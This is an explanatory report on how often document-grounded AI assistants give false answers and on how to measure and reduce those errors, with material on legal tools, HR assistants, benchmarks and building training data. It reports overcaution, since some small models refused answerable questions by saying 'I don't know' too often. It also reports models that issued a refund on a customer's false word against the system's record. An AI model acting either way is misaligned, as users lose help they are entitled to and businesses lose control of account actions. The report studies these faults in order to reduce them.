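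In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial products that answer lawyers' questions from large legal databases. They asked about 200 questions and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on about 33%. GPT-4 without documents hallucinated on 43%.

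Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered about 65% of questions accurately, whereas Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or no answer to more than 60%.

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, from May 2024, because it covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which was not meant for general legal research. The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse. Thomson Reuters also said that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask. LexisNexis said that its promise of hallucination-free answers applied to the linked citations, not to every statement.

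The objection about the questions is reasonable, since some contained a false premise, such as a ruling that a judge never made, and a set with fewer of these would probably produce fewer errors. But GPT-4 answered the same questions, so the comparison with it is still fair. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grounding, because the products differed from GPT-4 in more than their access to documents. The systems also date from 2024, and their suppliers have had more than two years to improve them.

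Later research suggests that the rate of false answers with grounding still depends on both the model and the question. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares combinations of search methods and models on questions about European data protection law and civil law. Keyword search with GPT-5 was the most reliable combination on questions that asked for an explanation of a rule. Keyword search with Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, produced at least one hallucinated claim in every answer to a civil law question with a false premise.

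General-purpose document tools make similar errors. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers contained a hallucination: 2 of 15 from Google's NotebookLM, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. With so few answers, NotebookLM's lower rate could easily be due to chance.

### Figures from deployed assistants

Companies that run HR and support assistants mostly publish resolution rates, the share of conversations that end without help from a person. IBM's figure of 6% of interactions passed to an HR specialist is an example. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 questions, passes on 60 and gives false answers to 5% of the rest. Its resolution rate is 94%, even though 47 people got a false answer. Better grounding could even lower the resolution rate, because the assistant would pass more people on when it doesn't have the answer.

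Bloomberg's pilot is more informative because Kabra and colleagues checked the citations in answers to about 500 of the questions staff asked. Llama 3.3 70B received retrieved documents, but 18% of its answers still cited a page that the search had not returned. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 31%, and it rose to 54% when the researchers told the model to add a citation after every sentence. Their method of checking copied passages before writing the answer reduced both models' rates to zero.

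The check also raised the share of answers that cited at least one expert-chosen document, from 73% to 93% for the larger model. But an answer can cite the right document and still misstate it, so even these figures don't measure the share of false answers. No company appears to have published the error rate of a deployed HR or support assistant with and without its documents.

### How large is the effect?

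The table shows the results of the comparisons that count errors. The last column is the drop in errors as a share of the errors made without documents.

| Comparison | What counts as an error | Without documents | With documents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuster and colleagues | Reply contains something false | 68% | 8–22% | 68–88% |
| Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Source missing or doesn't support the claim | About 60% | About 30% | About 50% |
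| Shi and colleagues, untrained model | Answer not even partly correct | 47% | 27% | 43% |
| Magesh and colleagues, different systems | Answer false or citation doesn't support it | 43% | 17–33% | 23–60% |

Averaging these reductions would be meaningless, because each row counts something different. For a company, the 43% is probably the most relevant, since it comes from real internal documents and a fairly recent model. It isn't a fixed property of grounding, however. The overall gain of 20 percentage points in that test combines the gain on questions where the search found a passage from the right area with the loss on the others:

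0.61 × 35.8 − 0.39 × 4.4 ≈ 20

If the search had found such a passage for 90% of questions, and the effect on each group had stayed the same, the gain would have been about 32 points. This estimate is probably too high, because the questions on which the search failed may also be harder to answer, but it shows how much the result depends on the search.

The reduction also depends on how the model behaves without documents. Suppose a cautious model receives 100 questions about private policies, declines 90 and invents answers to 10. With documents, it answers 80 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. It is now far more useful, but it gives two more false answers than before. If a model had invented answers to all 100 questions, the same documents would have reduced its false answers from 100 to 12. To find out how many false answers grounding prevents, a company therefore has to count wrong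 answers and refusals separately, both with and without the documents.

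## Where do grounded assistants still go wrong?

In October 2023 New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners, which drew on more than 2,000 of the city's own web pages about running a business. In March 2024 the journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Markup* that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, shops that they could refuse cash, and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites his report as an example of a system that failed in use after its developers had judged it capable. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut the chatbot down.

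As with Cursor's support bot, the answers alone don't show the cause. Shops in many other American cities are allowed to refuse cash, so the model could have answered from memory even if it had received the right page. The table uses the chair allowance to illustrate six possible causes and their remedies.

| Cause | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the passage | The assistant finds the page on office chairs but not the one on home working | Rewrite the question; make pages easier to tell apart |
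| The documents don't answer | An employee asks about contractors, whom no page mentions | Abstain |
| The question is unclear | "What's the limit?", when chairs, screens and internet each have one | Ask, or list the options |
| The documents conflict or are out of date | Last year's $250 page is still on the intranet | Remove or correct the page |
| The model prefers its memory | The page has an unusual deadline and the model gives a common one | Check each claim against the page |
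| The rules are hard to apply | A part-time employee has already claimed for a desk and moves to full-time work next month | Calculate the answer in a program, or hand over |

### The search misses the passage

In *MTRAG*, search worked much less well after the first turn of a conversation. Rosenthal and colleagues designed *MTRAG-UN*, released in February 2026, to be harder. It uses one turn from each of 666 conversations as a test task. Only 8% of the tasks are opening questions, and 28% have no answer or only a partial answer in the documents, compared with 15% in *MTRAG*.

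The tasks cover six document collections. Four come from *MTRAG*: Wikipedia articles, posts from a finance forum, US government pages and technical documentation for a cloud service. The two new collections are a set of about 4,500 web pages from banks and a set of about 4,600 from telecom companies. On average, the top five search results contained 32% of the relevant passages for banking questions and 39% for telecom questions, compared with 52% for the four *MTRAG* collections.

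Rosenthal and colleagues suggest two reasons. The bank and telecom pages are longer and link to each other more often, so an answer may depend on several pages. The collections also include several companies with very similar pages, so a search for the monthly fee on a checking account can return five passages about the right subject but the wrong bank. A company that searches only its own pages avoids that mix-up, but it may still have a dozen accounts whose pages differ only in a name and a few figures.

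Rewriting the customer's last message as a full question helped every search method. The table gives the average share of relevant passages in the top five results.

| Search method | Last message only | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 29% | 36% |
| Embedding search (BGE) | 25% | 38% |
| Embedding search (Granite) | 29% | 40% |
| Elser | 40% | 49% |

With Elser, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five from 39% to 52% for questions that make no sense without the earlier turns, and from 40% to 46% for the rest. Even with rewriting, about half the relevant passages were still missing from the top five.

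Supplying ten passages instead of five would raise Elser's 49% to 60%, but extra passages can also make answers worse. Katsis and colleagues measured this on 426 of the *MTRAG* tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.73 out of 1 when it received only the relevant passages, 0.68 when search results brought the total to five, and 0.66 when all the passages came from search. Most of the loss therefore came from adding irrelevant text rather than missing relevant text. However, some of these tasks had no answer in the documents, and GPT-4o received no passages for them in the first condition, which made it easier to abstain.

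When a model runs its own searches, the result depends on the model as well as the search tool. In *τ-Knowledge*, a banking support test from the customer service software company Sierra, Shi and colleagues gave different models the same embedding search. Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off found 28%. In a later update, they report that GPT-5.5 wrote more precise queries than GPT-5.2 and completed more tasks, with about 9 searches per task instead of 19. The strongest models also searched again when a customer mentioned something new, while weaker ones searched once at the start and relied on those results.

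The banking results suggest another remedy, which is to name the product and the customers it applies to in every section of a page. A passage taken from the middle of the page would then still include the details that distinguish it from similar passages. This costs less than a better model, but *MTRAG-UN* did not test it, because it compared ways of searching the pages and not ways of writing them.

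### The documents do not answer the question

A passage can be about the right subject and still not contain the answer. To capture this distinction, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question Q and a set of passages C as having sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient context with a question about which famous laboratory had the room number that supposedly gave the 404 "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error means and lists causes such as mistyped addresses and deleted pages is highly relevant but insufficient.

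Passages that are relevant but don't contain enough information to answer the question are dangerous because they can lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have abstained. Joren and colleagues compared how often three models abstained with and without retrieved passages.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
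| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is welcome, since the passages did answer some of the questions. The results for Gemma, a smaller Google model, are more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient passages may have been harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

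These models are old, and the questions were about general knowledge. Choubey and colleagues found the same effect in 2025 with newer models and company questions. They used the records of their invented software company to write 699 questions that the records did not answer. Without documents, GPT-4o recognised 88.7% of these questions as unanswerable. It recognised 28.8% with embedding search and 25.3% with embedding and keyword search combined. Models that ran their own searches recognised between 6% (o4-mini) and 64% (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

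No model handled unanswerable questions well in *MTRAG*, but some newer models do better. In *MTRAG-UN*, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models often answered that they didn't have the information, which Rosenthal and colleagues call a stark improvement. Most of the other models tested still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

One remedy is for the assistant to check whether it has sufficient context before answering, and to decline if it doesn't. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro make this check on 115 difficult examples, and it agreed with people's labels on 93% of them.

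In these tests, a strict rule of answering only when the passages were sufficient would have discarded many correct answers, because the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient. Often the model had already learned the answer in training. Sometimes the passages supplied one missing step, or the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed correctly. Few of these explanations apply to a company's private policies. A model won't have learned one employer's chair allowance in training, so if the passages lack it, a correct answer is mostly luck. A strict rule should therefore lose fewer correct answers in an HR assistant than it would have in these tests.

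Joren and colleagues propose a more flexible method, which uses the sufficiency check and the model's own estimate of its chance of being right to predict whether the answer will be false. The system abstains when that risk passes a chosen threshold. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10 percentage points, though it made no difference for Gemma on questions that combine several facts.

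Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions and answers 90, getting 70 right. With a stricter threshold, it answers 68 and gets 60 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 78% to 88%. Twelve people avoid a false answer, but ten lose a correct one and have to look elsewhere. The right threshold, like the right penalty for wrong answers, depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

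A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence is informative. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

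Training a model to abstain is less reliable. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned open models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. The models often gave more correct answers afterwards, but they still gave false answers more often than they abstained. For one of them, Mistral 3, training that increased abstention also reduced correct answers.

A high score on unanswerable questions can also hide excessive caution, so a company that tests only with these questions could choose the assistant that helps its staff least. In *MTRAG*, the two smaller Llama 3.1 models scored well on unanswerable questions because they said "I don't know" too often in general. When given the relevant passages, the smallest chose correctly between answering and abstaining on only 71% of tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-4o. Choubey and colleagues found a similar trade-off between search methods.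 A system that first mapped the company's records as a network recognised 63% of unanswerable questions, far more than the combined search, but it scored only 10 out of 100 on answerable questions, half the combined search's score.

### The question is unclear

If an employee asks "What's the limit?" and the company has several limits, an assistant goes wrong by replying "I don't know" or by giving only one of them, such as the limit for chairs. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote reference replies for questions like this. In these replies, if two or three readings are plausible, the assistant gives a short answer for each. If there are four to eight, it lists them and asks the user to choose. If there are more, it asks what kind of thing the user has in mind.

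Every model tested scored poorly on underspecified questions, including those that had learned to abstain on unanswerable ones. The models usually guessed at one meaning of the question, even though the prompt told them to say when they needed more information. The tests covered open models from 2025 and earlier, so the strongest current models may do better.

*τ-Knowledge* shows the same fault leading to wrong actions. In one task, a customer asks which account pays the highest bonus for referring a friend. Many models treated this as a question about credit cards and recommended several, although the bank's documents describe referral bonuses for other accounts too. Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching together accounted for about 23% of failures, the largest share of any cause Shi and colleagues describe.

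Assistants also go wrong when users disagree with them. In *MTRAG-UN*, models did worse when the user questioned or misunderstood the previous answer than when the user asked a follow-up. If an employee replies, "But my manager told me it was $250," the assistant should check the page again instead of repeating itself or giving in. Many models gave in during another banking task, where a customer claims that the bank has approved all of their disputed transactions, although the system has just reported that one is still under review. The models issued the refund anyway. Misplaced trust of this kind caused about 4% of failures.

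An assistant should ask for clarification when a question is unclear, but instructing it to do so is evidently not enough. A company could add a separate step that lists the possible readings of the question before the model writes its reply. It would also have to measure how often the assistant asks needlessly. *MTRAG-UN* doesn't measure this, because its judge for underspecified questions checks only whether the reply asks for clarification. An assistant that replied to every message with a clarifying question would get full marks on that part of the test.

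### The documents conflict or are out of date

Suppose the search returns both the current page, which gives a $400 limit, and last year's page, which gives $250. Joren and colleagues count contradictory passages as insufficient unless they also include information that resolves the contradiction, such as the date each limit takes effect. A sufficiency check could therefore catch this conflict, and the assistant could report that the pages give different limits.

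If the search returns only last year's page, the check still passes, because the definition requires only a plausible answer and $250 is plausible. Joren and colleagues chose not to require a true answer because a system answering a live question doesn't have one to compare with. A test question that Rashtchian and Juan describe shows how easily a page goes out of date. The question is how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since 2023, when sesame joined the list. A page from 2022 gives eight, and an assistant that confidently repeats it is faithful to its source but wrong.

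*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests models with passages that contradict each other, lack the answer, or state something false. Even leading models often struggled, and larger models weren't necessarily better.

Most other tests contain few such conflicts. Shi and colleagues generated their bank's documents from a single structured database of products, fees and rules, partly to prevent accidental contradictions. Real intranets grow over many years, and different departments write about the same rule. A company's assistant may therefore encounter more conflicts in use than in testing.

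Sierra's test design also suggests a remedy. If a company stores the chair limit in one place and every page draws on it, two pages can't give different limits. Where that is impractical, the company can assign each page an owner and a review date, and the system can leave overdue pages out of the search. Either measure removes the error before the model is involved. Better models and stricter faithfulness checks can't do that, because a model that closely follows an old page is doing what the company asked.

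### The model prefers its memory

A model may also receive the right page but give an answer that departs from it. *FaithEval* examines whether a model can stay faithful to its context "even if the moon is made of marshmallows". When a passage makes a claim like that, the model's answer can follow either the passage or what the model learned in training.

What a model remembers from training is an unreliable source for company policy, especially when the company's rule is unusual. If most employers allow 30 days for a claim and this one allows 60, the model was trained on far more text that gives the limit as 30.

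Memory can mislead a model about how a company works as well as about its rules. Choubey and colleagues gave models all the records needed for each question and no others, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 62. The researchers attribute the shortfall partly to the models' reliance on their own assumptions about business processes. When asked who had contributed to a product's previous release, models often named current team members who had only discussed it. That would be a sensible guess about an ordinary company, but the records showed who had done the work.

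A company can test for this fault by taking a real policy page, changing the limit to an odd figure such as $437 and the deadline to 43 days, and asking the assistant about both. An assistant that replies with a round number is not using the page. A program can check the answers for the two figures, so the test needs no expert or model judge. After deployment, checking each claim against the passages before the employee sees the answer should catch many of the same errors.

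### The rules are hard to apply

Some questions remain difficult even when the assistant has every relevant page. *τ-Knowledge* was designed to test such questions. It uses 698 documents from a fictional bank, about 195,000 tokens, covering internal procedures and products such as savings accounts and credit cards. In each of its 97 tasks, the assistant talks with a customer played by another model. The average task requires 9.5 actions, such as ordering a card or opening a dispute, and information from 18.6 documents.

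The tasks therefore require actions as well as answers, and the assistant succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. An assistant that explains the policy correctly but cancels the wrong card fails, so the failure rates below do not measure how often assistants give false answers. They are most relevant to companies that want an assistant to process claims as well as explain the rules for them.

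The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when five models searched the documents with text commands and when they received all the documents they needed. All five used a high level of reasoning.

| Model | Searched for documents | Received the needed documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% |
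| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |

Even with perfect search, the best model would still have failed six attempts in ten. About 14.5% of failures involved products that affect each other. For example, one customer wants the highest possible interest rate on savings. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take a particular credit card, but another savings account pays more without any bonus. Many models recommended the lower-paying combination of the credit card and the account with the bonus.

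Another 5% of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. For example, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and to raise their credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the assistant should request the increase first. Many models instead followed the order of the customer's requests. These percentages are approximate because Shi and colleagues used models to explain and group the failures. The causes they describe in detail cover a little under half of all failures.

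#### Succeeding every time

A single success rate doesn't show whether an assistant is dependable. For this, Shi and colleagues use pass^k, the probability that an assistant completes a task in all of k independent attempts. If T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the chance of success on task t, then:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ pₜᵏ

Two assistants can both succeed in half of their attempts but have very different pass^4 scores. If the first always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, its pass^4 is also 50%. If the second has a 50% chance on every task, its pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The company can find out which tasks the first assistant fails and send them to a person. This won't work for the second, because it is equally likely to fail on any task, and four customers with the same problem will usually get a mixture of right and wrong outcomes.

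GPT-5.2 with embedding search had the best pass^4 of any model that had to search, at 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks. It succeeded in 24.7% of single attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been only about 0.4%, so it behaved more like the first assistant than the second. Even so, it completed many tasks on some attempts but not others.

#### Later results

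Scores have risen quickly since March 2026. In Sierra's update, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 37.4% of attempts and had a pass^4 of 20.6%. Shi and colleagues write in the update that pass^4 more than doubled from 9.3%, but their own paper gives a figure of 13.4%, from which the increase is about half. The lower figure probably comes from the set-up with the best single-attempt score.

By the start of December, three models had scored above 50% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*: Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Models that have to find the documents themselves now do better than the best model did in March with the right documents in its prompt. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis moved to a newer version with updated tasks and a corrected grader. The old grader had wrongly failed some attempts that went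 astray and then recovered. In September, the firm replaced the test in its overall index with one of office software tasks.

Dependability has improved less clearly than accuracy. GPT-5.2's pass^4 was 54% of its single-attempt score in its most dependable set-up, and GPT-5.5's was 55%. Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 models released over 24 months. They tested the models on two sets of tasks and measured whether each one behaved consistently, coped with rewording and faults, and could predict its own failures. Accuracy rose noticeably over that period, but overall reliability barely improved.

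For simple rules, a company can avoid the problem by having a program apply them instead of the model. The assistant can ask how many hours the employee works, and the program can calculate the allowance and return the same result every time. This would also have prevented the credit limit mistake, since a program can block a new dispute until the other request is complete. Rules that depend on judgement, or on a dozen pages at once, are better left to a person for now.

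### Handing over to a person

Handing the customer over to a person is the last resort for all six causes, and governments are starting to require it. In October 2026, Mamdani's administration proposed a rule on automated customer service in New York. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that businesses would have to disclose their chatbots and offer customers help from a person. The chatbots would also have to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information, which goes further than California's new Act. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) adds that if the chatbot couldn't fulfil a request, the business would have to connect the customer to a person quickly.

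Assistants have to recognise when to transfer a conversation to a person. Shi and colleagues observed that when a customer became frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched for the bank's transfer procedure, while weaker models carried on with their original plan. A fixed rule is a useful safeguard, such as requiring the assistant to offer a transfer after two failed answers or whenever the customer asks for one.

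An assistant that passes questions to staff too readily gives them unnecessary work. If it receives 10,000 questions a month and passes on 6%, as IBM's did, staff have to handle 600. At 20% they have to handle 2,000, many of which the assistant would have answered correctly straight away. If the queue grows long enough, some employees will give up and guess, or ask a general-purpose chatbot.

A handover also works only if the person taking over can find out more than the assistant could. An HR adviser who opens last year's page, for example, will tell the employee that the limit is $250.

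## Who can write the example conversations for a new product?

When a company launches a product, it has a manual but no record of what customers ask about it. The company needs example conversations to test an assistant, and also to train it if the company decides to fine-tune. Somebody therefore has to make up customers' questions and write correct replies.

### What an example teaches

One training example contains a document, the conversation so far and the correct next reply, so a conversation with eight replies gives eight examples. Suppose the product is a dehumidifier. According to its manual, owners should rinse the filter every two weeks, and a red light means the tank is full.

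| Conversation so far | Correct next reply | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks how often to rinse the filter | Every two weeks | Answer from the manual |
| The customer then asks if the filter is safe in a dishwasher | The manual doesn't mention dishwashers, but support staff can check | Abstain when the document has no answer |
| The customer has rinsed the filter twice and is annoyed that the red light is still on | An apology, and an explanation that the tank needs emptying | Stay polite and correct the misunderstanding |

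Fine-tuning works by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | d, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here d is the document, c is the conversation, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct reply. If the model gives the token "two" a probability of 5%, that token adds 3.0 to the loss, compared with 0.05 at 95%. Every token in the reply counts equally, including any that the writer made up, so an invented sentence trains the model to make things up too.

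Each example includes its document, so it remains useful after the product changes. If a later dehumidifier needs rinsing once a month, the old example still shows the model how to find the interval in a manual. A company could therefore train its model on conversations about other products, as long as each conversation came with the right document.

### Why old transcripts are a poor substitute

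Support transcripts seldom come with the right document. *The 2nd FutureDial Challenge* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) released 2,751 real conversations from mobile phone support in China. In 5,939 of the 22,606 turns (26%), the agent had to look something up. Six customer service staff spent about a week labelling the conversations, inferring what each agent had looked up from what the agent then told the customer. If an agent misquoted a price, the wrong price would enter the reconstructed knowledge base and the reply would look faithful to it. Some lookups also concerned the customer's own account, which no manual covers.

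A transcript may not contain a correct reply. *RAFT* (2026), which concerns IT support, notes that some cases close because the customer stops responding, with no record of a useful investigation or outcome. Support cases also often contain personal data that a company has to remove before using them. According to *DialogPII* (2026), researchers who want to share real conversations need informed consent, ethical approval and extensive data protection procedures, which helps explain why so few such conversations are public.

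Other companies' transcripts would be of limited use. *Towards Automated Customer Support* (2018) describes support topics at different organisations as generally unrelated. Its training data came only from tweets about Apple support and excluded conversations more than sixty days old.

Even a company with many past chats may need to add to them. Veturi, Vaichal and colleagues (2024), in *RAG based Question-Answering for Contextual Response Prediction System*, built a system that suggests replies to support agents at a large retailer. They wanted test data with company questions, replies grounded in company articles, and unrelated questions that the system should not try to answer. They took 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from past chats, had a model write 4,785 more from the company's articles, and added 3,660 unrelated ones from a public collection.

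The unrelated questions were easy to recognise. Almost 99% of the articles retrieved for them scored below 0.7 for similarity, while 89% of those retrieved for company questions scored above 0.7. The dishwasher question is harder because it closely resembles the page about filters. A company that wants its assistant to decline to answer such questions needs examples of questions that resemble the manual's content but can't be answered from it.

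### Doc2Dial and MultiDoc2Dial

Researchers at IBM tried to fill the gap with public collections of invented conversations. For *doc2dial*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2020) selected 487 pages from US government websites about social security, veterans' benefits, motor vehicles and student aid. A program divided each page into short pieces of text, such as a condition and its solution. It then generated conversation outlines that specified who speaks at each turn, whether they ask or answer, and which piece of text the turn is based on.

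About 70 crowd workers turned the outlines into 4,793 conversations for $1.50 to $2 per conversation, so the writing cost less than $10,000. The outlines recorded the source of every turn, so nobody had to find it afterwards.

The drawback is that the program chose what the customers asked. In a sample of 700 outlines, writers rejected about 4% of the turns as impossible to write coherently. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers noticed some writers forcing awkward turns to fit, and writers earned the same either way.

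In *MultiDoc2Dial*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) cut up these conversations and recombined the parts, so that most of the new conversations moved between documents. Thirty crowd workers rewrote turns that no longer made sense. This produced 4,796 conversations based on 488 documents.

MultiDoc2Dial leaves out questions that the documents don't answer, so it gives a model no practice in abstaining. Doc2Dial includes some of these questions, but the researchers created them by inserting parts of conversations about other documents or subjects. Models recognised these easily, much as the retailer's system recognised unrelated questions.

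Models trained on these collections also did poorly on new subjects. In the standard MultiDoc2Dial test, the best models found exactly the right supporting text about 26% of the time. When the researchers left one of the four subject areas out of the training data and tested on it, the figure fell to between 8% and 12%. New documents alone probably don't explain the drop, since half the conversations in the standard test already used documents that weren't in the training data.

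The models were tiny by current standards, and a current model would start from a much higher level. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers' questions may differ from those of real users. A dehumidifier manual also differs more from a page about student loans than the four government subjects differ from each other.

### Two people, or one person and a model

Traditionally, two people write a conversation together, one playing the customer and the other the agent. Ashktorab and colleagues call this slow and expensive. Both people have to be available, and the one playing the agent has to know the product. *NatCS* (Gung, Moeng and colleagues, 2023) adds that people need training to play an expert agent convincingly.

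In NatCS, Amazon researchers had pairs of people act out support calls and had other people each write both sides of a call, then compared the results with real calls. Perplexity measures how poorly a small language model predicts the text, so varied conversations score higher.

| Conversations | Average number of turns | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier artificial collections | 14–22 | 4.9–10.4 |
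| NatCS, one writer | 60–71 | 11.6 |
| NatCS, two speakers | 66–72 | 11.7 |
| Real support calls | 53–100 | 15.5 |

On these measures, single writers did about as well as pairs, although the two groups covered different industries. Both groups had instructions to include habits found in ten real calls. For example, at least 60% of conversations had to include small talk, and in 20% the customer had to correct a detail. A company could similarly use a few old transcripts to show writers how its customers talk, even if they are about another product.

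Natural conversation can still include statements that the source text does not support. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined three collections in which people had a text to draw on as they talked. Between 62% and 67% of the sampled replies contained such statements, most often opinions or personal experiences. Models trained on the conversations usually made them more often than people did. On one collection, Wizard of Wikipedia, the rate was 62% for people and 81% for GPT-2.

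*FaithDial* (Dziri and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Wizard of Wikipedia edited to remove unsupported material. People found replies from models trained on it more cooperative and engaging, so writers don't have to stray from a document to sound friendly.

In a newer method, one person plays the customer, a model drafts the agent's replies, and the person corrects them. *RAGAPHENE* (Fadnis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool IBM used to create the MTRAG conversations. The annotator writes a question without seeing a document. The tool searches the collection and drafts a reply, and the annotator can remove irrelevant passages, search for better ones, request a new draft or edit the text.

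For a new product, it helps to have people write their questions before they see the manual, because people who are reading it tend to ask what it answers, in its own words. Without it, they are more likely to ask about things it may not cover, such as whether the product is dishwasher-safe.

Writing these conversations is still slow. Most of the 31 annotators in a survey by Fadnis and colleagues said a good conversation took them more than 30 minutes on average. At that rate, the more than 5,000 conversations created with the tool would have taken at least 2,500 hours, over a year of full-time work for one person. The IBM researchers don't time pairs of people on the same task, so it isn't clear how much time the newer method saves.

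The annotators thought quality would suffer most if they could no longer edit the replies, and next most if they lost the feature that highlights words shared by the reply and the passages. For MTRAG, Katsis and colleagues report that 92% of turns needed a repair. A review then reduced 126 conversations to 110. Mixtral 8x7B, an old model, wrote the drafts, and a current model's drafts should need fewer repairs.

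A company with a single manual may not need a search tool. Fadnis and colleagues mention a competing system, First-AID, which also lets annotators edit a model's replies but uses a small set of documents loaded in advance.

### An experiment with false drafts

An annotator who corrects a model's drafts may accept a false one. Ashktorab and colleagues tested this risk with 34 employees of their own company, about a quarter of whom worked in HR. Each person completed eight tasks, which gave 272 replies. Each task included an HR document averaging about 555 words, a conversation that ended with a question, and a suggested reply. Participants could keep the suggestion, edit it or write something else. The instructions warned that the AI might be wrong and told them to check its suggestions against the document.

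The researchers picked the tasks from 302 conversations, four with sound suggestions and four with hallucinated ones. They also tested three interventions, which they call cognitive forcing functions, designed to make people think before accepting a suggestion. Each person had one intervention, active in half of their tasks.

| Intervention | How it worked | A complaint from users |
|---|---|---|
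| Formulate | People wrote their own reply before seeing the suggestion | Editing a draft is easier than starting from nothing |
| Read First | People read the document before the rest of the task appeared | The document appeared again on the next page |
| Highlight | Colour marked the sentences in the document most similar to the suggestion | The marked sentences seldom contained the answer |

The replies averaged 5.77 on the six yes/no quality questions when the suggestion was sound, and 4.34 when it was hallucinated. People used 92% of the sound suggestions at least in part, but only 13% of the hallucinated ones, so they usually recognised a hallucinated suggestion. The interventions did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinated suggestions.

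When their intervention was inactive, people in the Formulate group used the AI's suggestion in 61% of tasks, compared with 42% in the Highlight group. The researchers suspect that the Formulate group relied on the AI more when spared the extra work, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

#### Keeping the false answer and the true one

Earlier research on AI advice mostly concerned decisions, where a person either follows a recommendation or rejects it. With text, people can do both at once. In one task about booking hotels for personal travel, the model wrongly suggested that the employee could use the corporate credit card. One participant kept the suggestion, "Yes of course you may use [Corporate Credit Card]!", and then added the correct rule that employees book personal travel with their own card.

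The participant had found the right answer, but the reply contradicts itself. An employee who reads only the first sentence will use the wrong card. As a training example, the reply would teach a model to produce both the false statement and the true one. A reviewer who checks only for the correct rule would approve it.

False suggestions sometimes still misled people who had written their own reply first. One person in the Formulate group first wrote "I am sorry but I do not have that information." After seeing the suggestion, they submitted its false claim that benefits might fall or stop depending on income.

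#### How far to trust the result

People who rejected a false suggestion must also have written worse replies than people who received a sound one, because the false suggestions that people used can't account for the whole fall in quality. If the 13% of replies that used a hallucinated suggestion had all scored 0 and the rest had scored 5.77, the average would still have been 5.0, well above the actual 4.34.

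They may have done worse because they had no good draft to start from, or because the questions were harder. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same four questions had hallucinated suggestions for everyone. One of them, about days of maternity leave, can't be answered from the document. A better test would give half the participants a sound suggestion for each question and the other half a false one.

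The paper's user types are also hard to reconcile with its main result. It classifies 19 of the 34 people as "underreliers", whom it defines in one place as people who never used a sound suggestion. By that definition, people could have used at most 44% of the sound suggestions, but the paper reports 92%. It is simpler and more useful to compare people by whether they used any false suggestions. The 12 who did scored about 34 to 36 out of 48 across all their tasks, while the others scored about 43.

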